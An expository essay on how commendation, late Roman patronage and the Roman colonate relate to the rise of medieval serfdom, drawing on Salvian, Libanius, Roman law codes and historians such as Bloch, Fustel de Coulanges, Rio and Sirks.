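# Commendation and the rise of serfdom: protection traded for freedom

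## Free cultivators, lords and serfs: terms and timeline

In commendation, a free person in early medieval Europe placed himself under a lord's protection and owed him service in return. A serf was a cultivator who belonged to a lord by birth, owed him dues or labour, and could not leave without his consent. Historians have long linked commendation to serfdom, saying that free farmers who feared violence or hunger submitted to powerful men, and that their descendants were serfs some centuries later. Whether this account holds depends on what happened in particular places and on who counts as a serf.

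### What a free cultivator could do

A farmer who counted as free in northern Gaul around the year 750 might be poor, and he might rent some or all of his fields. He could still leave the district once he had settled his debts, and he could marry without asking a landlord. If a neighbour seized his meadow, he could take the matter to the public court, where the count, the king's officer for the district, presided. He could sell any land he owned outright (an allod, in the medieval term) or pass it to his children. Free men also owed the king service in war, which the French historian Marc Bloch (1886–1944), in his chapter for *The Cambridge Economic History of Europe*, counted as an honourable duty.

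A serf of the year 1200 had lost most of this, or had to pay for it. *Marc Bloch, historian of servitude* (Pierre Bonnassie, 1990) sets out the three marks by which Bloch chiefly recognised a French serf. Chevage was a yearly payment per head, by which the serf acknowledged his personal bond to the lord. The rule against formariage forbade him to marry outside the lord's own people without leave, which usually cost money. Mainmorte was the lord's claim to all or part of what the serf left at death. The marriage rule mattered because a marriage between estates raised the question of who owned the children. *Histoire des institutions politiques de l'ancienne France* (Fustel de Coulanges, 1890) lists, among the lawsuits that arose on the great estates of the Frankish kingdoms, quarrels between two landowners over the children of such couples.

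English lawyers of 1220–50 described the villein, the English serf, as a slave in relation to his lord but free in relation to everyone else. He could therefore sue other people, but in most matters he could not sue his lord.

"Lord" covers several kinds of power. *The Manor*, a chapter of the German sociologist Max Weber's economic history, separates three: the holding of land, the possession of people, and political rights, especially the right to judge, which a lord had either usurped or received by grant. Someone with only the first is a landlord whose tenants may be free, while the people under someone with all three are closer to subjects. The usual setting was the manor, or seigneurie, where the lord kept part of the land (the demesne) and peasants held the rest. John Munro's University of Toronto lecture notes describe manorial peasants as ranging from servile to free, under a lord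 who almost always held a court. In Carolingian Gaul, according to Bloch, tenants usually owed several days' work a week on the demesne, and without that labour the lord's fields would have lain fallow.

Contemporaries could not always say who was a serf. In 1251 the men of Orly, near Paris, refused to pay the canons of Notre-Dame a tallage, a tax that the canons claimed the right to set at will. Bonnassie retells what happened next from Bloch's first article. The canons imprisoned sixteen of the men, and when the village appealed to the queen, Blanche of Castile, they imprisoned the rest. When she asked for an enquiry, they locked up the women and children as well. The queen then went to the cloister with armed men and freed the prisoners. Several dozen witnesses gave evidence in the case that followed, but it ended without establishing whether the people of Orly were the cathedral's bondsmen.

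### Slave, colonus, commended man, serf

A slave was property. Some slaves lived in the master's house and ate his food, while others had a cottage and a plot and lived much as tenants did. A colonus was a Roman tenant farmer, free in law, though imperial legislation tied some coloni to an estate so that its owner could recall them if they left. A commended man was also free. He had placed himself under a protector, by choice or because circumstances forced him to, and might have surrendered his land in the process. Fustel stresses that little about the position of such people was settled in the seventh century. They expected to keep using the land they had given up, and often to pass it to their children, but no law fixed how far they had to obey their protector or whether they could end that obedience by moving away.

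A serf inherited his condition, as a slave did, but he had his own household and holding, which local custom gave him some power to keep. Historians use "unfreedom" for every legal status below that of a free person, from outright slavery to light hereditary duties. The word lets them describe people without having to choose between "slave" and "serf" when neither fits well. Alice Rio builds her *Slavery After Rome* (2017) around the term. Visintini's review, *Rio, Slavery After Rome, 500–1100*, explains that she treats unfreedom as a strategy landowners used to control land and labour.

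The Latin of the documents blurs these distinctions. *Servus*, the source of the word "serf", meant a slave in Rome. *Mancipium*, another Roman word for a slave, appears in early medieval estate records for people with farms of their own. *Homo*, "man", could mean a dependant of almost any kind from the sixth century onwards.

By the ninth century, scribes were having trouble classifying tenant land as "free" or "servile". Great estates divided this land into units called manses, and the servile ones were smaller and carried heavier burdens. Bloch counted 1,430 free manses and 191 servile ones on the lands of the Paris abbey of Saint-Germain-des-Prés. But the labels no longer matched the tenants' own status, since many coloni held servile manses and some slaves held free ones. The compiler of the survey of another abbey, Saint-Maur-des-Fossés, sometimes dropped the labels and sorted the same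 holdings by whether the tenant owed work with his hands or with a plough team.

In 1946 the legal historian Leo Verriest attacked Bloch for calling most manorial peasants serfs. Verriest accepted as serfs only those whom the charters call *servi* or *homines de corpore* ("men of the body"). These were a small minority, and he thought they descended from the slave women of the Frankish period. If he was right, few free people ever became serfs, and the familiar story of peasants trading freedom for protection has very little to explain.

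Bonnassie concedes a good deal to him, agreeing that *servi* are few in the Latin charters from between the Loire and the Rhine, and that men whom everybody treated as free sometimes paid all three of the dues Bloch considered servile. Against this, Bonnassie cites testimony of 1252 in which the archbishop of Sens treated mainmorte and the marriage rule as enough to make a man a bondsman. He also points out that "serf" had a much wider sense in the spoken languages. This second argument seems weaker. The troubadour Peire Vidal's sneer that King Philip Augustus behaved like a serf or a townsman is poor evidence of anyone's legal position, though it is decent evidence of what poets thought of peasants.

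Sales of people are harder to dismiss as evidence of serfdom. In 1236, in Roussillon, Pons of Vernet and the lady Jusiana sold Martin Ysarn, his wife Maria, all their children and all their goods for 850 sous. The sellers called Martin "our man" rather than a *servus*, so anyone who counts serfs by looking for that word will miss him.

### From about 300 to 1500

| Period | What changed |
|---|---|
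| About 300 to 400 | The emperor Diocletian (284–305) and his successors rebuilt the Roman land tax, and later emperors tied many tenants to the estates where officials had registered them. |
| 400 to 500 | Imperial government in the West collapsed. The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. |
| 500 to 850 | Frankish kings ruled Gaul and eventually much of western Europe. Free people commended themselves to lords and churches, and some sold themselves. |
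| 850 to 1000 | The Frankish empire broke up amid civil wars and raids by Vikings, Magyars and Muslim fleets. |
| Around 1000 | Castles multiplied, and their holders took over justice and taxation in the country round about. |
| Around 1200 | Lawyers in England and Catalonia wrote serfdom into law as a hereditary status. |
| 1350 to 1500 | After the Black Death serfdom faded across most of the West, while lords east of the Elbe began to impose it. |

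Slavery continued after serfdom began, so the periods overlap more than a table can show. Bloch cites a ninth-century estate of the Italian abbey of Farfa with 93 slaves fed by the house and more than 1,400 tenants, so slave labour was already marginal there. In southern France and Catalonia, the last mentions of *servi* in the old sense date from the decades around 1000. In England, slaves still made up about 9 per cent of the rural population recorded in Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, and Bonnassie suspects that this figure is too low.

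Serfdom declined just as unevenly. In University of Toronto notes on the decline of serfdom, Munro dates its slow erosion in western Europe to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when English and Catalan lawyers were defining it more sharply in law. Historians also disagree about how sudden the change around 1000 was.

### The familiar story and its authors

Fustel de Coulanges (1830–1889) asked how the people of Gaul went from obeying a public authority under Roman administration to obeying lords. He rejected the explanation, given by many scholars before him, that Germanic invaders had conquered the country and made serfs of the defeated. He argued that not one line written between the fifth century and the twelfth identifies the peasants as Gauls and the lords as Germans. He also found similar arrangements among Slavs, Hungarians and the Irish, and concluded that such arrangements were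 neither Roman nor German in origin.

Fustel looked instead to slow changes in private life, and above all to patronage, the protection that a powerful man gave in return for something. He drew on the fifth-century priest Salvian, among others, to describe its late Roman form. His pupil Camille Jullian, who finished the book after Fustel's death, wrote in its conclusion that patronage spread again in the fifth century, until a very small number of powerful men protected a very large number of people.

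Fustel rejected the idea that lords had subjected the peasants by force, on the questionable ground that no medieval writer records such a struggle. A single war of conquest would probably have left a trace in the chronicles, but thousands of local seizures might have left very little, since the victims could not write.

Bloch gave the story its best-known form in *Feudal Society* (1939–40). In the chapter that Heller reproduces in *Marc Bloch on the Feudal Society*, he argued that lordship grew because the state had lost much of its power to protect people and their kin could not fill the gap, so they attached themselves to a strong man nearby. Often the same person depended on one man and protected another. In *The fief*, another chapter of *Feudal Society*, Bloch says that most of those who commended themselves in the Frankish period wanted food as well as protection, and that lords often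 wanted property.

His *Cambridge Economic History* chapter suggests how an arrangement between two people could outlive them both. A small owner surrendered his land to a protector and received it back with new obligations. The agreements did not say exactly what the holder owed or how long he would keep the land, because both sides assumed that local custom would settle these questions. Custom almost always made a holding hereditary, so the son took over both the land and its obligations without having agreed to them.

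Bloch's account is more complicated than the version usually attributed to him. In a passage that the blog Resolute Reader (2014) quotes, he described both "the urgent quest for a protector" and usurpations of authority, "often by violent means". He also held, as Bonnassie notes, that most manorial subjects slid into serfdom "without any special agreements", through long usage, violence and shifts in legal opinion, so the typical serf's ancestor may never have commended himself to anyone.

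Bloch and Fustel also disagreed about the ancestry of serfs. Fustel treated serfdom as a continuation of slavery, while Bloch thought that only a small number of serfs descended from slaves. He traced the great majority to coloni, freedmen and small owners, whom the law had regarded as free in Charlemagne's day. Bloch is therefore more the source of the idea that free people became serfs on a large scale, though the idea that patronage reorganised society owes more to Fustel.

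Later writers have kept this outline but changed the emphasis. In *The Feudal Synthesis*, an extract published by Verso Books, the Marxist historian Perry Anderson traces serfdom to both the Roman colonus and the free Germanic peasants whom warriors pushed into "quasi-coercive" commendation. Some economists have recast the arrangement as a contract that exchanged labour for protection.

Other historians doubt this outline. Rio finds no steady progression from Roman slavery to serfdom, and the review *Rio, Slavery After Rome* (2018) adds that early medieval people who sold themselves could often limit the sale to a fixed term. Many people who accepted a lord's protection stayed free, and many others kept their own land. Bloch himself wrote that hereditary dependence never took in the whole rural population of any country. Rollo-Koster (2026), reviewing the criticism of his work since the 1970s,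 goes further, saying that allods predominated. Lords also imposed much of the bondage by force. Bonnassie argues that eleventh-century castle-holders did so when they brought free peasants under their command. In that period, a donor in the Auvergne could give away fifty peasants and the dues they owed, along with fifty pigs and fifty sheep.

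## Patronage in the late Roman countryside

Most of the detail about late Roman patronage (*patrocinium*), the paid protection that Fustel put at the centre of his account, comes from two angry writers. Libanius, who taught rhetoric at Antioch in Syria and owned land nearby, complained to the emperor around 390 that patrons were ruining landlords and town councillors. The priest Salvian, writing in Gaul in the 440s, accused patrons of ruining their own clients.

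### What villagers feared and what patrons sold

The Roman state relied on local notables to collect its taxes. Eva Sanford, in the notes to her translation of Salvian's *On the Government of God* (1930), explains that the ten leading men of each town had to hand over everything their district owed. Town officers also had a large say in the periodic revisions of the tax register. These men were curials, members of the town council. A curial who had to raise a fixed sum could spare himself and his friends by charging poorer people more.

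Tenants also had reason to fear their landlords. In a speech about prisoners, Libanius says that a landowner needed only a few words to bring an official with fetters to his estate. Price's Oxford thesis, *The Role of Military Men in Syria and Egypt*, describes other pressures on Syrian villages. Villagers had to take their lawsuits to the city, where influence mattered a great deal, and where land was short they fought their neighbours over fields and water. Syria also had short, severe droughts. A farmer who borrowed to survive one could seldom clear the debt after a good harvest, because crop prices fell. So he went back to the same lender, who now had a reason to keep him going and became his patron.

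A patron with friends in the administration could get a tax assessment changed. Price cites an early fourth-century papyrus from Egypt in which three landowners persuaded a village secretary to load heavy public duties onto a fourth. The three landowners and thirteen other people under their patronage escaped these duties almost entirely.

Sometimes a patron raised the money for villagers' taxes. Near Cyrrhus, in Syria, tax collectors arrested some villagers who could not pay and flogged others, until a hermit named Abraam borrowed the sum from friends in Emesa. The villagers promptly made him their regular patron. Patrons also settled quarrels within a village and supported the villagers in court. When some of Libanius's own tenants appeared in court at Antioch, the judge asked them who they were, whom they were troubling and in whom they placed their hopes. Price thinks this was a routine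 question, which suggests that judges expected any peasant who reached a city court to have somebody supporting him.

Villagers usually gave their patron regular gifts of produce, and sometimes labour, but a greedy patron could take far more. Libanius attacks one imperial official, whom he calls Mixidemus, for buying a small plot in a village and then threatening to ruin the inhabitants until he controlled all of it. Mixidemus took large gifts at every season and had his clients' wives serve in his household. Yet Libanius also mocks him for jumping up to do his clients' bidding whenever a letter arrived from the fields, so they evidently got some help in return.

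In Salvian's Gaul, patrons mainly sold protection from the Roman government and the people who ran it locally. Defence against invaders, which is so important in the familiar account of commendation, hardly figures here. Salvian mentions people who fled to forts in fear of the enemy, but only as a comparison for those who fled to rich men's estates because of taxes.

### Salvian on the price of protection

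Salvian first describes how the rich shifted the tax burden onto the poor. When envoys arrived from the imperial court, the leading men of a town voted new levies in their honour and left poorer people to pay them. When the government reduced the taxes of bankrupt towns, the same men shared the reduction among themselves. A law of 410, which Sanford cites, supports Salvian's account by warning against attempts at "relieving the rich and destroying the needy."

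Many people escaped by going over to the Goths or by joining the Bagaudae, bands of rebels in Gaul and Spain. Salvian writes in chapter 8 that the rest of the poor stayed because they could not take their fields and houses with them. Instead, they put themselves under the protection of the powerful and became, in his words, "the surrendered captives of the rich".

Salvian did not object to protection itself, and says he would praise the patrons if they gave it out of humanity. He was angry that they sold it, and at the price they asked. Clients had to hand over most of their property before they received any help. The father was safe for a time, but his sons lost the farm they should have inherited. Salvian compares this with an ordinary sale, in which the buyer at least gets something for his money. Here the patron, as the seller, "gives nothing and receives everything". That is an exaggeration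 by Salvian's own account, since the parents did get some help. His stronger complaint is that the father bought a few years of safety with property that would have supported his children for much longer.

Some people then went on paying tax on land they no longer had. Sanford's notes cite a law of 319 that describes how this could be arranged deliberately. Men were taking advantage of other people's temporary difficulties to acquire the best farms, on condition that they held them free of tax and did not make up the arrears. A seller desperate enough to accept those terms would have agreed to remain liable for a farm he no longer owned. In other cases, the old owner's name may have been left on the register by mistake. The government therefore knew of the abuse Salvian describes more than a century before he wrote.

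It is less clear that the people who paid tax on lost land had also sought a patron. In this part of the chapter Salvian writes of robbers and of invaders who "swooped down" on poor men's estates, which suggests seizure rather than even an unfair contract. He seems to have conflated farms that their owners signed away with farms that stronger neighbours took.

The last stage involved people who had lost their farms, or had fled from the tax collector because they could not keep them. Salvian says that the shrewder ones, or those sharpened by necessity, went to the estates of the rich and became coloni, tenants who no longer owed the tax directly. Sanford remarks that this looks harsher than keeping one's land under a patron, and yet Salvian considers it the wiser course, which makes sense if the tax was the main burden. In chapter 9, Salvian describes how the owners took these people in as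 strangers and gradually came to regard them as property, so that men whom everyone knew to be freeborn ended up as slaves. He compares the estates to the house of Circe, the sorceress who turned men into beasts.

### Soldiers as patrons in Syria

Libanius's speech *On Patronages*, which Price dates to between 388 and 392, is about people who benefited from having a patron. Some villages around Antioch belonged to many small owners who farmed the land themselves. These owners gave wheat, barley, fruit and gold to the soldiers stationed among them. In return, according to Libanius, the soldiers sat in the middle of the village, full of meat and wine, and let the inhabitants rob their neighbours, divert their streams and foul their wells.

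In Heil's German translation, *Übersetzung Patrocinienwesen und Curialenproblem*, the tax collectors ask politely at first, meet with contempt, and raise their voices. When threats fail, they start to seize people, and the villagers bring out stones. The collectors return to the city with blood on their clothes and learn that they must pay the full amount themselves or be whipped. They sell their slaves and then the family land, and ask forgiveness at their fathers' graves as they leave.

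Translators disagree about whom the collectors threaten the villagers with. Heil thinks it is the village headman, who is too weak to stand up to the patrons. Price argues that it is the provincial governors, because Libanius uses the Greek word *archontes* for imperial officials and the villages of northern Syria had no magistrates of their own. Price's case is good. If he is right, the story is more alarming from the emperor's point of view, since a village with the local garrison on its side could ignore the governor of Syria.

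Libanius had a personal grievance too. Some Jewish tenants, whose families had worked one of his estates for four generations, decided to determine for themselves how he should treat them. He took them to court. The judge first jailed the tenants, which Libanius says he protested. Their supporters then took gifts of grain and fodder to "the general", and the judge's manner changed. He dragged the case out, ruled for the tenants, and swore that he had been impartial.

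Price identifies the general as the commander of the eastern field army, who lived in Antioch, and thinks that the officer in charge of the local detachment took the tenants to him. He also argues that the tenants wanted better terms and did not plan to leave, since tenants who wanted to leave would have done so and avoided a trial. Price doubts that Libanius's defeat was typical, because the governor was probably already hostile to him and most men of Libanius's standing would have won.

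So in Syria a patron could strengthen a tenant against his landlord. Price goes further and rejects the old view that rural patronage was essentially a road to serfdom. He sees no sign that the soldiers were building up estates, and suggests that the army moved its officers too often for them to settle. This is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because Libanius was hostile to the soldiers and did accuse Mixidemus of building up estates. Price has weaker support for his assumption that the soldiers also did the peaceful work of a patron, such as lending money and settling disputes. They may well have done so, but Libanius does not mention it.

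People without a patron may have lost the most. When a protected village paid less tax, others had to pay more. Good patrons were always scarce, and richer villages could offer them more. Price concludes that the worst effects of patronage came from its scarcity, and that it widened the gap between prosperous and poor villages.

He also observes that the terms depended on what the client already had. Many farmers around Antioch grew olives and vines as well as grain, so they had something to offer, and a patron who demanded too much would have damaged his own income. The poorest peasants might find a patron only on terms that reduced them to serfdom. Conditions were worse in Gaul. Sarachu (2007), in *Las relaciones de patronazgo en la Galia (siglos IV-V)*, points out that the western government was losing territory while its military costs rose, so it demanded higher taxes from fewer people,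 and small farmers suffered most. A Gallic smallholder looking for help in the 440s was in a much weaker position than Libanius's tenants, who had given grain and fodder in return for protection, and he may well have had to give up his land.

### Why emperors fought patronage

Libanius told the emperor that a village which stoned its tax collectors was weakening the army. He argued that a curial, or town councillor, who had to make up the missing tax sold his property and could then no longer serve on the council. As councils shrank, the cities suffered, and then the troops. Libanius was a landowner pleading for his own class, and Price notes that he leaves out the tax favours that men of that class arranged for their own clients. But his reasoning about revenue was sound. Where councillors guaranteed the taxes with their own fortunes, every village that stopped paying left them with less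 to cover later shortfalls.

The Theodosian Code, the collection of imperial laws published in 438, has a title (11.24) on the patronage of villages. Price summarises its second law, of 368, as directed against people who gave up ownership of their land to obtain patronage at the treasury's expense. The fourth, according to Sanford, set very heavy fines. In a law of 395, in the title on town councillors, the government complained that many people were hiding "under the shadow of the powerful" to avoid what they owed. In 468 the eastern government invalidated wills that served to buy patronage. The usual explanation for this severity, given by Vasilief in *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, is that poor men were using their neighbours' protection to escape their obligations to the state.

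Revenue may not have been the only motive. A Japanese article, *Legislation in the Later Roman Empire* (2011), argues that emperors also designed the patronage laws with peasants' interests in mind, and that the concerns of several classes shaped late Roman legislation. If a farmer gave his land to a man too powerful to tax, the farmer lost his property and the treasury lost its income, so a law against the transfer served both. But the law did not address the tax demands that had sent the farmer to a patron.

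These laws did not work very well. Libanius reminds the emperor that a law against the practice already exists and says it was issued in vain. Scholars have proposed four surviving laws as the one he meant, but Price finds that none of them fits and concludes that the law is lost.

The laws in Title 11.24 are eastern. The first, of 360, deals with cultivators in Egypt, and western emperors seem to have issued nothing comparable. The absence of a western law is poor evidence that western peasants did without patrons, since Salvian describes the practice in Gaul and the loss of Libanius's law shows how incomplete the Code is. Western emperors may also have been less willing or less able to confront great landowners.

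### How far to trust Salvian

Salvian argued that God was letting barbarians defeat the Romans because the Romans deserved it. This gave him a reason to make Roman society look as bad as possible beside its enemies. He says that the Franks, Huns, Vandals and Goths knew nothing of such injustice, and that the Romans living under the Goths all prayed never to return to Roman rule. Some of them probably preferred the Goths, but he can hardly have known that all of them did.

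Rio (2012), in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100*, shows that Salvian used *pauperes*, "the poor", for anyone whom the Roman state had oppressed, though historians have usually taken the word to mean peasants. His *pauperes* included people who joined the Bagaudae or went over to the barbarians, many of whom he describes as well born and well educated. They look more like local notables who had lost out politically than like starving farmers. Salvian even writes "we poor men", which makes sense if "poor" means powerless but not as a description of his income. In Rio's view, he was writing about bad government and brought in the rural poor mainly to make the troubles of this excluded lesser elite look worse.

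Salvian's use of the word "slavery" fits this reading. Roman writers had long used the loss of freedom as an image for the loss of political influence. Rio adds that Christian writers also saw slavery as a spiritual danger, because a slave who lived in fear was almost bound to lie and steal. Accusing the rich of enslaving free men was therefore about the most damaging thing Salvian could say of the people who governed Gaul.

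Rio's argument about his purpose is convincing, but he still describes small farmers. The gentlemen appear in the chapters about flight to the barbarians. When he discusses patronage, he writes of tiny fields, little possessions and little houses, and Sanford takes these diminutives as evidence that independent smallholders still existed in Gaul. He could have exaggerated the peasants' sufferings for political ends without inventing the peasants themselves. Rio accepts that people did give up their freedom, perhaps more often than historians suspect, but she disputes the picture of helpless victims in a collapsing society.

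Even if she is right, the outline of the bargain still stands, because much of it does not depend on Salvian. The law of 368 confirms that people gave up ownership of land for patronage, and the law of 319 that some buyers left the tax with the seller. Libanius, writing about fifty years before Salvian, confirms that country people paid powerful men to keep tax collectors away.

Salvian writes as though nearly everyone without power faced this choice, but no surviving source shows what share of Gallic farmers took a patron or lost their land to one. Archaeology is little help because, as Sarachu notes, excavating a modest farm cannot reveal whether the family living there owned or rented it. Historians therefore rely on Salvian for the condition of small owners, where they are least able to check his account.

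Rio also thinks it implausible that clients were evicted from their property. A patron who had just acquired a farm needed somebody to work it, and the man already there was the obvious choice. If clients stayed, "the beggary of the children" is misleading. A client's son may have kept ploughing his father's fields as a tenant, but lost the right to sell them or leave them to his own children. That would still have been a serious loss, and it would fit the later history of dependence better than widespread beggary would.

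The claim that landowners turned free coloni into slaves is the hardest to assess. Libanius, who had no reason to favour tenants, similarly wrote that some landowners in Syria treated the people who worked their land "as slaves". But both the claim and Libanius's remark describe how landowners behaved, and in law a colonus remained free.

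## How Roman tax law tied tenants to estates

By Salvian's time an estate owner could reclaim some of the coloni (tenant farmers) who left him. Historians call this condition the colonate. No surviving law established it. The emperors who legislated about it seem to have worried mostly about unpaid taxes and landowners who took in one another's workers, and nothing suggests that they meant to create a new class of unfree peasants.

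The earliest surviving law on the coloni of private estates, Theodosian Code 5.17.1, dates from 332. *Augustine's Letter 20* (Hoffman 2009) prints it in Latin and English. Constantine ordered anyone found with a colonus under another man's authority (*iuris alieni*) to return him to his place of origin and pay the colonus's poll tax for the time he had kept him. Coloni who were only planning to run away could be put in chains, a slave's punishment meant to make them perform "the duties, which befit freemen", so Constantine evidently still regarded them as free.

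Constantine did not explain how one free man came to be under another's authority, presumably because his officials already knew. Imperial estates had been able to recall their coloni since at least 319, so the practice began earlier, and historians have to infer its origins.

### Credit, labour and the tax register

Boudewijn Sirks, a legal historian at Oxford, gives the fullest recent explanation. In *The colonate in the Later Roman Empire* (2022), he traces the colonate to a private contract known from third-century Egypt. As he explains in *The colonate in the west of Europe after ca. 500 AD* (2024), a farmer might need credit after a bad harvest, when he could have to choose between eating his grain and keeping it for seed, with rent or taxes still to pay. There is no sign of moneylenders in the countryside, so the likely lender was a rich landowner. A farmer who owned his land could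 mortgage it, but a tenant had little to pledge except the plough and donkey he needed, and a hired hand often had nothing.

Such people could offer their labour instead. Under the Egyptian contract called *paramonē*, the debtor promised to be available whenever the creditor wanted him, and his work replaced interest and perhaps repayment too. He therefore had to live on or near the estate. At this stage he was a free man with a debt, and the arrangement could end when he finished the agreed work or the term ran out.

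The advance could also cover the poll tax, a charge on each person separate from the land tax. In that case, Sirks argues, the landowner could enter the agreement in his estate's tax declaration, which listed coloni and slaves under separate headings. The tax office could then demand the money from the landowner first. If the colonus paid for himself, the entry served only as security. Battistella (2025), reviewing Sirks's book *The Colonate in the Roman Empire*, agrees that landowners were guarantors and not, as some historians have supposed, tax collectors. Landowners volunteered for this role, presumably because they wanted the labour.

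The entry also changed the farmer's legal status. According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s notice of *The colonate in the Roman Empire* (2025), he came under the landowner's authority, on the model of a Roman father's authority over his children. He could no longer dispose freely of his property, and he could bring only a few kinds of lawsuit against the owner. The owner could demand work from him and recall him if he left. He was now bound to the estate until formally released. On this account, a farmer who borrowed to get through one bad year did not regain his freedom by repaying the debt.

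The bargain still had advantages for the tenant. The authorities would not pursue a registered colonus for his tax, and he could buy food and goods from the landowner on account. Syrian villagers wanted much the same from their patrons. But patrons helped people avoid taxes, while landowners guaranteed that the treasury would be paid. This difference probably explains why emperors punished patronage and enforced the colonate.

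The credit contract in this reconstruction appears in the papers of Heroninos, who managed part of a large Egyptian estate, which Sirks dates to 249–268 in a chapter of his book, *The Colonate between Theodosius' Code and Diocletian and the Third Century* (2024). The move from the contract to the tax register is an inference. Sirks writes that the arrangement "must have come into the reach of the imperial administration" at some moment, which he connects with Diocletian's tax reforms. A ruling of 293 or 294 does deal with a colonus who sold property he held under an owner's authority, but Battistella objects that this man need not have been a colonus in Sirks's sense, listed in the register and with a fixed place of origin on the estate.

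Battistella suggests that the terms of the private contract may have passed into public law one at a time, as officials settled disputes. This seems more likely than a single transfer. Emperors often legislated in answer to questions from governors or private citizens, as Gebara da Silva (2021) notes in *Duties and Rights of Landowners and Tenants in a Late Roman Law*, so the rules on coloni grew out of many separate decisions. A gradual process would also help explain why no founding law survives.

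### How the bond passed to children

A marriage between a colonus and a free woman was valid, but Roman lawyers treated it as unequal, and the children of an unequal marriage took their mother's status. A bound mother's children were therefore coloni, but the estate would have lost a free mother's children, because they would have been free.

Under an old decree of the Senate, the *senatusconsultum Claudianum*, a free woman who refused to end a union with another person's slave became a slave herself, and so did her children. Fourth-century emperors extended the decree to marriages with coloni, so that the landowner kept the children whichever parent was bound. Justinian abolished the decree in the early 530s, but then allowed landowners to recall coloni from such marriages so that estates would not lose their workers. Anyone born a colonus was bound regardless of what he himself had borrowed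 or agreed to.

Marriage could also bind a free adult. The western emperor Valentinian III (reigned 425–455) complained of wanderers who came to an estate looking for food, clothing and shelter, began relationships with women there, and then left. He ordered any freeborn man who wanted to marry a colona to register his residence on the estate. The man kept his freeborn status but had to remain on the estate.

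### Free coloni who could not leave

If the bond secured the poll tax, it should have ended wherever the government abolished that tax. To prevent this, emperors ruled in 371 that the coloni of Illyricum, in the Balkans, had to stay on the land "not by tax, but under the name and title of coloni". When Theodosius I and his sons ended the poll tax in neighbouring Thrace in 393, they feared that coloni would think themselves free to leave. The same law therefore declared that such people, although they seemed freeborn, should count as "slaves of the land to which they have been born". Anyone who took in another landowner's colonus had to return him with his family and property and pay two pounds of gold. Gebara da Silva prints the law in full, in a lightly altered translation by Bruce Frier and colleagues.

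Gebara da Silva points out that this law restricted landowners too, since they could not hire whom they liked. The emperors put steady harvests and tax payments first. Tenants lost most of their power to bargain for better terms by threatening to leave, because any landowner who took them in risked a heavy fine.

Sirks distinguishes two kinds of coloni from this time on. The registered colonus (*adscripticius*) was under the landowner's authority and owed poll tax. The "free" colonus (*liber*) was no longer under that authority but still had to live and work on the estate. In Sirks's view, the coloni of Thrace and Illyricum became free in this limited sense when the poll tax ended. The law of 393 is hard to reconcile with that view, because it gave the landowner "the power of an owner" over them as well as a patron's duty of care.

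A second route to this condition involved thirty years' service, but historians disagree about what the law did. The law, Justinian's Code 11.48.19, is usually credited to the emperor Anastasius (491–518). On the traditional reading, which Vasilief follows, it bound free tenants who had lived in the same place for thirty years. They could no longer leave, but they kept their personal freedom and their right to own property. In *The Colonate in the East under Justinian* (2024), another chapter of his book, Sirks argues instead that the law released registered coloni from the landowner's authority after thirty years. They gained control of their property and could perform public functions, but they still had to stay, work and pay poll tax.

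Battistella offers a third explanation. He suspects that landowners in Illyricum were claiming that ordinary workers were runaway coloni, whom they had acquired by keeping them for thirty years, and that Anastasius answered with a compromise. He also raises two problems with Sirks's reading. Anastasius sent the law to the prefect of Illyricum, where, according to Sirks himself, the coloni had been "free" since the fourth century. And in a later law that builds on this one, Justinian wrote of people *remaining* free, an odd word for people just released from someone's power. The traditional reading, or something close to Battistella's version of it, therefore seems safer. On all three readings, thirty years on an estate gave no one the right to leave it.

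Coloni gained little by running away, even for thirty years. Under a law of Valentinian III, a fugitive's old landowner lost his claim after that time, but the landowner with whom the fugitive had spent those years acquired him. Battistella wonders how this worked in practice, since a runaway had every reason to hide his status. In the East, Justinian's law treated a colonus who stayed away as if he had never left, as long as his parents, children or other relatives lived on the land and farmed it. In the translation that the Medieval Sourcebook reprints, Justinian reasoned that part of the man's body, in a way, remained on the farm through his family.

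### A status of birth alone in the West

In the West, tenants remained bound to estates even after the link with taxation disappeared, while in the East the tax registers continued to matter. The best evidence for the West is the edict that Theoderic the Great, the Ostrogothic king of Italy, probably issued around 500 for both his Roman and his Gothic subjects. Some twenty of its sections mention coloni, often as *originarii* (people bound by origin), but none mentions the poll tax. Sirks wonders whether the government had given up the poll tax in return for a slightly higher land tax, which was easier to collect.

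These coloni should have gone free by the logic of the original arrangement. As Sirks remarks, "a security disappears with the debt it is set for". He attributes their continued subjection to the texts that western lawyers used. A few imperial laws, including Theodosian Code 5.18.1 and three laws of Valentinian III, dealt with the descent of coloni and the recovery of runaways. Their drafters took the tax arrangement for granted and did not describe it. Lawyers who read these laws in isolation could conclude that a person was a colonus simply because a parent had been one. If Sirks is right, a hereditary status emerged partly from a misreading. His explanation is plausible and accounts for the silence about taxes, but nobody at the time recorded reading the laws this way.

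Theoderic's rules were also harsher than those of earlier emperors, who had barred coloni from bringing most lawsuits against their landowners. Under Theoderic, a colonus who sued his master or testified against him faced death, as a slave did. If a colonus had children with a woman from another estate, his master took two-thirds of them and her master took the rest. After a woman had been away from his estate for more than twenty years, a master could no longer reclaim her, but he could still claim the children she had borne while away.

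A free man who seduced a colona could, with her master's consent, declare in the town's records that he would live under that master's authority. He then had to stay even after she died. If he refused, he owed the master two slaves. If he could not afford them, he faced a severe flogging and forced labour for the nearest town.

### Was every tenant bound?

For most of the past two centuries, historians assumed that the colonate covered the whole Roman peasantry. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the idea its modern form in 1822, when he looked for a legal condition common to all the coloni in the Theodosian Code. Serfdom was still a current issue in Germany. Prussia had abolished it in 1811, but Saxony did so only in 1832.

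Sirks, in *The Colonate in the Roman Empire* (2024), reviews explanations of the colonate, the system that tied tenants to estates. Fustel de Coulanges thought that tenants had gradually become dependent on their landlords, and Roth Clausing stressed their debts, along with exhausted soil and falling tax revenue. Other scholars argued that as the supply of slaves dwindled, the owners of great estates let out their land in small plots and then tied the tenants to it. Others held that Diocletian made landowners responsible for their tenants' taxes and compensated them by tying the tenants to the land. Some historians saw the colonate as part of a broader policy that made every essential occupation hereditary.

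Sirks does not reject these accounts outright, since debt and taxation are part of his own explanation, but he objects that they assume a change affecting the entire empire and all its farmers. If the bond began with an individual agreement, it arose only where a landowner was rich enough to give credit and a farmer was poor enough to need it. A law of 399 supports him by showing that only certain provinces used this form of registration. Another imperial law made landowners answerable for their coloni's taxes but excluded anyone who owned land, however little, and was registered under his own name. Sirks also warns against judging the size of the colonate from the number of laws about it, observing that Roman jurists wrote a great deal about guardians for the insane, yet nobody concludes that much of the population was insane.

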